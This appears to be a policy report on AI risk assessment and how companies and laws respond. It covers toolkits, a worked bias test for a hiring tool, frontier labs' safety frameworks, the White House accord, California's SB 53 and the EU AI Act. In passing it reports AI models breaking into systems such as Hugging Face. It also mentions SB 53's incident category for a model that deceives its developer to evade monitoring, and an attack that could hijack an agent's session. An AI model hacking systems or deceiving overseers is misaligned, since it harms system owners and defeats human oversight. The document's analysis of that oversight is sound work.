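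The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is for public bodies, but a company could use most of it. Users work through questions in nine categories, including fairness, security and redress. They enter each risk in a workbook and score it with a likelihood-severity matrix. They then compare the result with how much risk the organisation's leaders will accept, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 5%, so a 4% chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1.

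Microsoft's impact assessment template requires more writing and produces no overall score. A team describes each intended use, lists the people it could affect, and sets out the possible benefits and harms for each group. The team also considers failures and misuse. Koessler and Schuett class the template with tools for societal risks in general rather than catastrophic ones.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is broader still. It divides the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system and its setting), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). A firm can use the framework to check what it has forgotten, but must choose its own tests and limits.

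There is little evidence that such tools help people find harms they would otherwise have missed. Mökander and Floridi cite earlier research in which checklists helped organisations identify risks, and other research that warns of box-ticking. One AstraZeneca employee told them that working with the ethics team had raised new points to consider. But they were describing the audit, and did not measure its effect on the company's AI systems. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a study based on interviews with 34 people in the field, found that audits often lacked any measure of success.

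### An example: a 40-person firm with a hiring tool

Suppose a firm with 40 employees sells software that ranks job applicants. It sends each application to a large developer's language model and shows recruiters the highest-ranked candidates. The hours and results in this example are invented.

| Step | What the firm does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Answers ten questions, such as whether the tool affects who gets a job | 3 |
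| Risk tier | Applies a written rule to decide how thorough the assessment must be | 1 |
| Harms | Discusses what could go wrong with recruiters and recent job applicants | 20 |
| Supplier | Sends the developer five questions and reads its documents | 16 |
| Bias test | Compares the tool's treatment of men and women | 50 |
| Report | Writes up the evidence, the unknowns and the proposed safeguards | 24 |
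| Decision | A named director questions the team and decides | 6 |
| Review | Sets a date, a list of triggers and an automatic repeat of the bias test | 10 |
| **Total** | | **130** |

This work would cost about $7,300 at $56.40 an hour, the average wage California used in its estimate. The hours are less than 0.2% of what 40 people work in a year. A first attempt could easily take twice as long, since California allowed nearly as many hours for the extra paperwork alone.

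**Screening and tier.** The firm's rule puts any product that affects a person's job, home, credit, health care or safety in the top tier. The EU also treats hiring tools as high-risk. Top-tier products need evidence from the supplier, a test and a director's decision. An AI tool that drafts the firm's newsletter needs only a one-page record.

**Evidence from the supplier.** The firm asks which version of the model it is using, whether the developer will announce changes, whether anyone has tested the model for bias in hiring, how long the developer keeps applicants' data, and whether its terms allow this use. The developer answers everything except the question about bias, so the firm records that answer as unknown and relies on its own test. AstraZeneca had a similar problem. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data."

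**The bias test.** The team takes 500 past applications, with permission, and makes two versions of each that differ only in details that indicate the applicant's sex, such as a first name. The tool shortlists 150 of the male versions and 120 of the female ones. In 50 pairs it chooses only the male version, and in 20 only the female one. If sex made no difference, these 70 pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

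The team then removes names and similar details from each application before it reaches the model. When the team repeats the test, the tool chooses only the man in 9 pairs and only the woman in 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

This test would not show whether the tool marks down people who have taken time off to raise children, most of whom are women, because both versions of an application have the same career history. To find that out, the firm needs its customers' actual shortlisting rates for men and women. Tests for bias by ethnicity or disability involve more sensitive data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has extended the legal basis for using personal data in some bias checks.

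The chief operating officer decides whether to allow the release, rather than the head of product, who earns a bonus on sales. California similarly requires approval from someone with the authority to take part in the decision. The officer allows the release on two conditions: recruiters must be able to see every applicant, including low-ranked ones, and rejected applicants must be able to ask for a person to review their application. The officer schedules a review for six months later.

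So a small firm can do a useful assessment of a product like this one. It would need much more help if it trained a frontier model, because having few employees doesn't make a model less dangerous.

### Effort in proportion to stakes

Tiers save work because specialists can ignore most routine cases. Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies give staff checklists so they can make routine decisions themselves, but point out that these decisions can add up to a larger risk. A director should therefore see a list of all the low-tier approvals from time to time. Someone outside the product team should also check the tier, since the team can save weeks of work by choosing a lower one.

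The depth of an assessment should depend on the possible harm, not the size of the firm, because a 40-person company might rank a million applicants a year. Small firms have a fair claim to shorter forms, since fixed costs take a larger share of their income, but their size does not reduce the harm to an applicant they reject. The EU's relief for small firms is reasonable as long as it reduces paperwork and not testing. This distinction could affect many companies, because the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business Safe Bets* found that more start-ups build high-risk systems than people assume.

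### Box-ticking

A team can fill in every box on an assessment form without thinking about the product. AstraZeneca's auditors tried to avoid this by asking open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. The audit was most productive when auditors and in-house experts argued about how to measure a model's properties.

The small firm can get some of the same benefit by asking for evidence of each "yes" in the assessment. If an employee writes that applicants can challenge a rejection, the director should ask for the web page where they do this and try to use it. The report should also state what the team changed because of the assessment. If the team changed nothing after assessing a high-risk product, the director should ask what they looked for.

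Firms can also avoid difficult questions by leaving projects off the list. AstraZeneca had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to choose projects for close examination. One manager insisted that his team did no AI, only standard statistics on a large scale. AstraZeneca responded to such disputes with examples of what its rules covered, including automated statistical tests that inform decisions affecting people. A firm of 40 people can list all its AI tools in an afternoon, and it should include any software that affects decisions about people, whatever the technique.

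### When to repeat an assessment

An assessment describes a product on one date, so it can go out of date as quickly as frontier developers' risk reports. California requires an update within 45 days of a material change and a review at least every three years, according to Kegler Brown. Canadian government departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.

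Forty-five days is too long for the hiring tool. If it ranks 200 people a day, 9,000 applicants could pass through a changed version before the firm had to update its assessment. The firm should repeat the bias test before it switches to a new model. It should also run the test every week, in case the developer changes the model without telling anyone. Other events should trigger a wider review:

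- a customer wants to use the tool for a new type of job or in another country;
- the shortlisting rate for women falls well below the rate for men;
- an applicant's complaint turns out to be justified;
- the developer reports a security failure or changes its terms.

The firm can also set conditions under which its approval expires. It might approve the tool only for office jobs, with names removed, on the tested version of the model, and until 1 June. If any condition fails, the approval lapses, and recruiters see applicants in the order they applied until the director renews it. The firm is then under pressure to finish the review, because its customers have no rankings until it does.

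Repeat assessments should take less work. California assumed that later years would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first, which for this firm would mean about 20 to 40 hours a year. Reassessing after a change of model could take longer, because the team may have to repeat the supplier questions as well as the test.

### Using AI to write and check assessments

An AI model can turn notes into a report, find the relevant terms in a supplier's documents, and compare new versions of those documents with old ones. In the example, this might halve the 24 hours of writing. It would save less time on the discussions with recruiters and applicants, and none on the director's decision.

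The main danger is that a polished report can hide that nobody has done the work. A model may describe a complaints process that the firm never set up, or list harms that would apply to any hiring tool. If the firm checks its tool with the same model that ranks the applicants, the model may miss its own errors. Staff could also expose applicants' personal data by pasting it into a public chatbot.

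The team should write its own list of harms before asking a model what is missing, because people who see a finished list are less likely to look beyond it. An employee should open the document or test result behind every factual claim in the draft and delete any claim that has no such source.

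## Do firms act on assessments when no law compels them?

As far as the public can tell, firms usually do not act on assessments when no law compels them. The most direct evidence is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), in which Casper and colleagues examined how AI companies responded after outsiders found a significant risk in their models. For 154 of 179 such findings (86.0%), they found no specific, proportionate response that the company had made public.

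The researchers began with 1,120 findings about frontier models, taken from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They kept a finding if it was adverse, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. That left 211 findings, of which 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. Using developers' own standards makes it harder for them to dismiss the findings as trivial. But a finding that a model rates women lower would probably have been excluded, because most frameworks don't cover discrimination.

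To count as a response, a company's action had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company announced and credited to the finding. For example, testers might report that a model will explain how to break into a hospital's network if the request is written as a poem. A new filter would count if the company announced it and named the testers' report as the reason. A blog post thanking the testers would not count, nor would an unannounced filter.

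The study's main limit is that it measures only documented action, so the 25 findings with a response (14%) are a minimum. If companies had fixed half of the other 154 problems without saying so, the true share would be about 57%. Companies may keep quiet because describing a fix can show attackers where the weakness was, and crediting a critic can be embarrassing. Their public reporting also lacks detail. Brundage and colleagues found that the documents companies publish with new models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. The study also left out anything testers told a company privately before release, when a model is easiest to change.

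Even so, a hospital deciding whether to use a model can't rely on a fix that nobody has disclosed. The Belfer Center researchers found some sign that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

### What companies promise, and whether they do it

Companies' safety frameworks commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have scored much higher by adopting what was already in the others' frameworks.

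Much of the wording left companies free to do as they liked. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A company could follow such a framework and still release a model that alarmed its own testers. However, SaferAI helped write the standard it graded these documents against, and a careful company may do more than its framework requires.

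Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that sixteen companies had kept the eight commitments they began signing in July 2023. They asked 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

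Some of the low scores are misleading. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in public, several signatories were not mainly model developers, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. High scores are hard to interpret too, since a company might have published its safety tests even without the commitment. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor them, so outsiders couldn't distinguish a company that kept its word privately from one that ignored it.

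The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. The scale runs from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). The table compares the scores with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

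| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

Only Meta improved. The changes among the highest-ranked companies are too small to mean anything, especially because the institute had added indicators on military use and safety incidents, and each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence. The comments on individual companies are more useful. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

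The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models neared a danger threshold.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

From its first version in September 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop training a model, or to withhold it, if safeguards fell behind the model's dangerous capabilities. The commitment had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of the model and against requests for help with biological and similar weapons, because its tests could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in the policy.

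Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, removed the automatic stop. The company now commits to holding back a dangerous model only if the company has a significant lead over its rivals. If its competitors have strong safeguards, it plans to at least match those safeguards. The policy doesn't clearly cover the case where a close competitor has weaker safeguards, which may be the most likely one.

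Anthropic also replaced its fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a "strong argument" that a risk is under control. It lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but doesn't promise to adopt all of them alone. In return, it added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, it now needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors.

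The company mainly cited competition, arguing that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, also thought that people can write more honest risk reports when the reports don't automatically block anything. This is plausible, because an employee who knows that a "high" rating will cancel a launch has a reason to write "moderate".

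Critics replied that Anthropic now decides for itself whether its own argument is strong. The old thresholds were valuable because the company had to obey them even when that was expensive, or admit publicly that it had not. Some people had also relied on the pledge when making important decisions. A company that no longer expects to pause may also stop maintaining its ability to do so. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its own retreat.

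The critics have the stronger argument. A company can reasonably refuse to stop alone, but that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Under the new version, the company's caution depends partly on how its rivals behave. Anthropic has become more open, and its risk reports contain admissions that no rival has matched. But the policy now constrains the company much less, because people with a launch at stake can nearly always persuade themselves that their argument is strong.

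### Assessments that did lead to changes

An assessment's effect on a firm is clearest when an outsider finds one specific fault. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that a skilled attacker could have used to take over the computer session in which the agent was working. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. It had no other obvious reason to make the repairs then, so the assessment almost certainly caused them.

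METR's work on gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, had a narrower effect. Before the release, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It asked METR and other outside experts to criticise this method. According to the document OpenAI published with the model, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. For example, it added a test of whether the model could fix faulty laboratory procedures. The reviewers clearly caused these changes, and OpenAI explained which recommendations it had rejected. But the changes improved the evidence about the model without adding a safeguard, and OpenAI still released it.

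Anthropic found a fourth break-in by one of its models while staff were gathering material for a review by METR. The discovery was partly luck, since METR hadn't asked about that incident, but without the review staff might never have opened the files that revealed it. Outside reviews can therefore be useful even before the reviewer has read anything, because employees have to collect and organise their evidence.

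A company's own tests can also lead it to restrict a model. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some for under $50 a run, and the company kept the model from the general public. The test results are the most likely reason for that decision, since withholding a popular product costs money. Anthropic's written policy doesn't explain it, because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, came out in June 2026.

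The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 is harder to attribute to an assessment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.) Two critical reviews that METR had published in the preceding weeks may have contributed. But Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and a general worry about the pace of progress would explain it equally well. The effect on risk may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

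These cases show that companies sometimes act voluntarily, most readily when the fault is specific and cheap to fix. There is less evidence that an outside assessment has ever made a company abandon a launch.

### Who can put pressure on a company?

Public criticism can hurt a company's recruitment and its relations with regulators, and SaferAI cites research finding that companies often responded to public grades for these reasons. Meta might be an example, since its score rose in 2026 after it published a more detailed framework. But the Future of Life Institute points out that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so the law may explain the change. Reputational pressure is also weaker when the public can't see the problem.

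**Customers.** A large business can refuse to buy from a supplier that fails to provide evidence. This already works for data security. American software companies routinely pay for an independent report on their security controls, known as SOC 2, mostly because corporate customers ask for one. But customers mainly protect themselves. A recruitment agency will insist that its applicants' data is safe, but it may save money with a hiring tool that marks down women and never notice the bias. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack has no contract with the attacker to cancel.

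**Insurers.** An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. After heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers began to require basic precautions such as a second login step. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company can treat an exclusion as a warning, but can't learn from it which safeguard to fix. Insurance also depends on the law, because a company needs liability cover only if its victims can sue.

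**Investors.** A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has reason to worry about AI accidents, because some of those companies, such as hospitals, banks and insurers, would pay for them. A venture fund with much of its money in one AI developer gains more from a fast launch. Such venture funds usually have more influence over a young company than pension funds do. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, investors pressed for his return.

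Staff can influence a firm because skilled researchers are hard to replace, but the concessions they win may last only as long as they keep objecting. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute says leading developers generally reversed such bans between 2024 and 2026.

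Employees can also resign. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week of each other, warning of the risks. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge later the same month. Resignations alert the public, but the company then loses the people most likely to object next time. Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid someone to criticise the company, can stop others from speaking freely. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing one.

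### Competition

Competition discourages firms from acting on assessments voluntarily. Suppose two developers both find that their next model needs three more months of safety work. Each would rather both wait than both launch. But if one waits alone, it loses customers, and the public still faces the other's unsafe model. If one launches while the other waits, it takes the market. Each therefore has a reason to launch whatever the other does, even though both would accept a rule that bound them equally.

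The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all recently expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development, on the condition that several well-funded companies, including some in China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None has offered to stop first. SaferAI found a similar dependence on competitors in several safety frameworks, which measure a model's risk relative to what other companies have released.

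Rivals can also copy each other's good behaviour when it is easy and visible. After Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. A company can get much of the good publicity just by making a promise, and can then save money by doing less than it promised.

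Apollo Research's terms are more generous than those of many earlier reviews. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, on topics including whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

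### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has been making safety promises for decades, while AI companies have done so for only a few years. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. A few years later, the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and communication with neighbours. Every member had to sign up, but in the programme's first decade the association didn't require outside checks or expel companies that fell short.

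*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It took emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report, and adjusted for each factory's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

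A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), was even less favourable. It used data up to 2001 and estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

This probably happened because all members shared in the programme's good name, while each could save money by doing less than it had promised. The companies with the worst records had the most to gain from that name. Neither study was randomised, and members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The factories also reported their own figures. But two studies with different methods found no sign of the improvement the industry had promised, and the association later made outside certification compulsory.

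The comparison with AI is imperfect. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public, whereas a few famous companies dominate frontier AI. A journalist can easily follow six firms, so it is harder for one of them to escape notice. But King and Lenox could measure pollution without relying on the programme, because the law already required factories to report it. Nobody has comparable data for most AI risks, so a voluntary programme could fail for years before anyone could prove it.

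### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", to hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to examine internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that the government might later turn these steps into law.

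A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force works with the companies on the accord. At its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a report on risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of control over models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It also asked one of its vice chairs to set up ways to report incidents.

The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the White House then published:

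- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The plan improves on the 2023 commitments because an outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, and because it combines the internal controls, independent checks and board oversight that assessors have long recommended. It may already have had some effect, since OpenAI said its agreements with the four evaluators were part of keeping its promises under the accord.

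However, the deadlines are mostly for setting things up. As Stan notes, auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on New Year's Eve, then wait years for a result. The standards due in January are internal, so each company can set the criteria its auditor will apply. One company might have its auditor examine biological weapons and internal AI agents while another has its auditor check only whether staff filled in the right forms, and both could announce that they had passed.

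The published commitments also don't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor may see, who will read the report, or what a company must do if the audit finds problems. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of an administration that can hurt it in other ways. The threat of government retaliation could be powerful under this administration or the next, but it would depend on the officials in charge, not on the auditor's findings.

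## What does legal enforcement add?

Legal enforcement adds most when a public authority can check a company's assessment and make the company act on it. Few AI laws give an authority these powers. Most require companies to publish something but let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

A law can compel four things, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Disclosure.** The company must publish its policies or results, whatever they are.
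- **Assessment.** The company must study the harm it could do, but chooses how.
- **Assessment to a standard.** Somebody outside the company fixes the method or judges whether the study is good enough.
- **Action.** The company must reduce the risk, or delay or withdraw the product, if the result is bad.

For the hiring tool that shortlists women at 60% of the men's rate, a disclosure law would make the employer publish whatever figures it already had, which might be none. An assessment law would make the employer check for a gap. A standard would specify how to calculate the gap, so the employer couldn't choose a flattering method. Only a duty to act would make the employer repair the tool or stop using it.

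| Law | The most it compels | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, and obedience to a safety framework that the company writes itself | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
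| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit with a fixed calculation but no pass mark | $500, then $1,500 for later violations |
| US National Environmental Policy Act | An adequate study before a federal agency decides, whatever the study shows | No fine, but a court can halt the project |
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general-purpose models | Assessment and reduction of risk; the European Commission can order changes or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
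| EU Digital Services Act, for very large platforms | Yearly assessment, audit and reduction of risk | 6% of worldwide turnover |

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

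Each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

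SB 53 sets no limit on risk. One developer could promise to stop at a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and another at 10%, and each would break the law only by breaking its own promise. A developer can also change its promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was in force when Anthropic removed the automatic stop from its policy in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change. A strict framework gives a company more ways to break the law than a vague one, so company lawyers have a reason to prefer wording such as "may consider".

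The law lets the state's attorney general sue a company that ignores its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Employees who assess such risks can report a danger to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). A year earlier the dispute would have been about a voluntary promise, but now it could lead to a court case.

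The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably matters more. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by California Assembly staff. The same changes limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

SB 53's definition of an incident mattered within a year. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require that somebody is hurt or that a catastrophic risk has already done harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this shows a materially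 greater risk of catastrophe. Developers therefore don't have to report most near misses, although regulators could learn from them without anyone being hurt.

The law can also miss dangerous models. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the computing threshold, even though American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

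### Who verifies what companies disclose?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53, is more favourable. It argues that AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who act early may entrench a bad policy, while those who act late leave people exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, public bodies check the companies' claims, and the evidence then helps lawmakers write better rules. The study also argues that California must strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully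 automates AI research.

These are large gaps, since "verify" would in practice mostly mean outside evaluation and incident reports. SB 53 does not provide for inspections or require companies to hire auditors, so the critics are right about the law as it stands. The study's defence depends on what California does next, and some of the people behind the study now have a stake in that. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

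New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53 and tightened parts of it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York will require the same framework as California but give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. The New York law also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, with broad power to write further rules. That office could be New York's most important addition, because it can ask for more information without a new law. Enforcement begins in January 2027. New York also weakened its law before it took effect, cutting the maximum penalty for violations after the first from $30 million to $3 million.

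Illinois will add the yearly audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe each failure and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. This only partly answers the complaint about verification, because the auditor checks the company against its own framework. A company that honestly followed a weak framework would still be reported as compliant.

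Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws act as a national standard because developers will offer their models in all three states. The Washington think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found that the strictest American bills failed while laws that mirror industry practice passed. California and New York both considered mandatory outside checks and dropped them. SB 53 and similar laws therefore mostly require companies to do what the better ones already did. This helps with a company that would otherwise publish nothing, but it puts little pressure on the leading companies.

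### The European Union's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The Office can demand documents. If they are insufficient, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or take it off the European market.

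Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion, which is thousands of times California's maximum for one violation. A developer that refuses to provide information or access can be fined up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The Commission can also settle a case by making a company's voluntary commitments legally binding, and therefore expensive to break.

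The European rules are also broader than the American ones. They include manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that the most advanced models may pose, while the state laws set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. (One version of New York's law set the casualty figure at 100.) But the Code of Practice, which most large developers use to comply, lets them define their own levels of acceptable risk. The AI Office can reject a company's reasoning, but it has no numerical limit of its own to judge it against.

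On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have already prepared their documents and worked out which rules applied to them. Developers whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. Mätzler's firm, which represents model developers, found the office much more cooperative before August.

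The office was right to request information early, because it can find gaps before companies get used to them. But these requests are the mildest of its powers, and a company can answer every question without changing any of its models.

The office may struggle to use its stronger powers. Christoph reported in May that the unit responsible for the riskiest models was small, and that few outside experts could evaluate such models. A report from the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. But the office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser, and secure channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Gao Ya (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a member of the European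 Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

People harmed by ordinary businesses will wait longer for protection. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National authorities will enforce most of these rules, and Gao reports that by March 2026 only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point.

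### New York City's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that screens applicants with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must post the results and tell applicants about the tool. An employer whose tool shortlists women at 60% of the men's rate would have to publish that figure, but Local Law 144 would let it keep using the tool.

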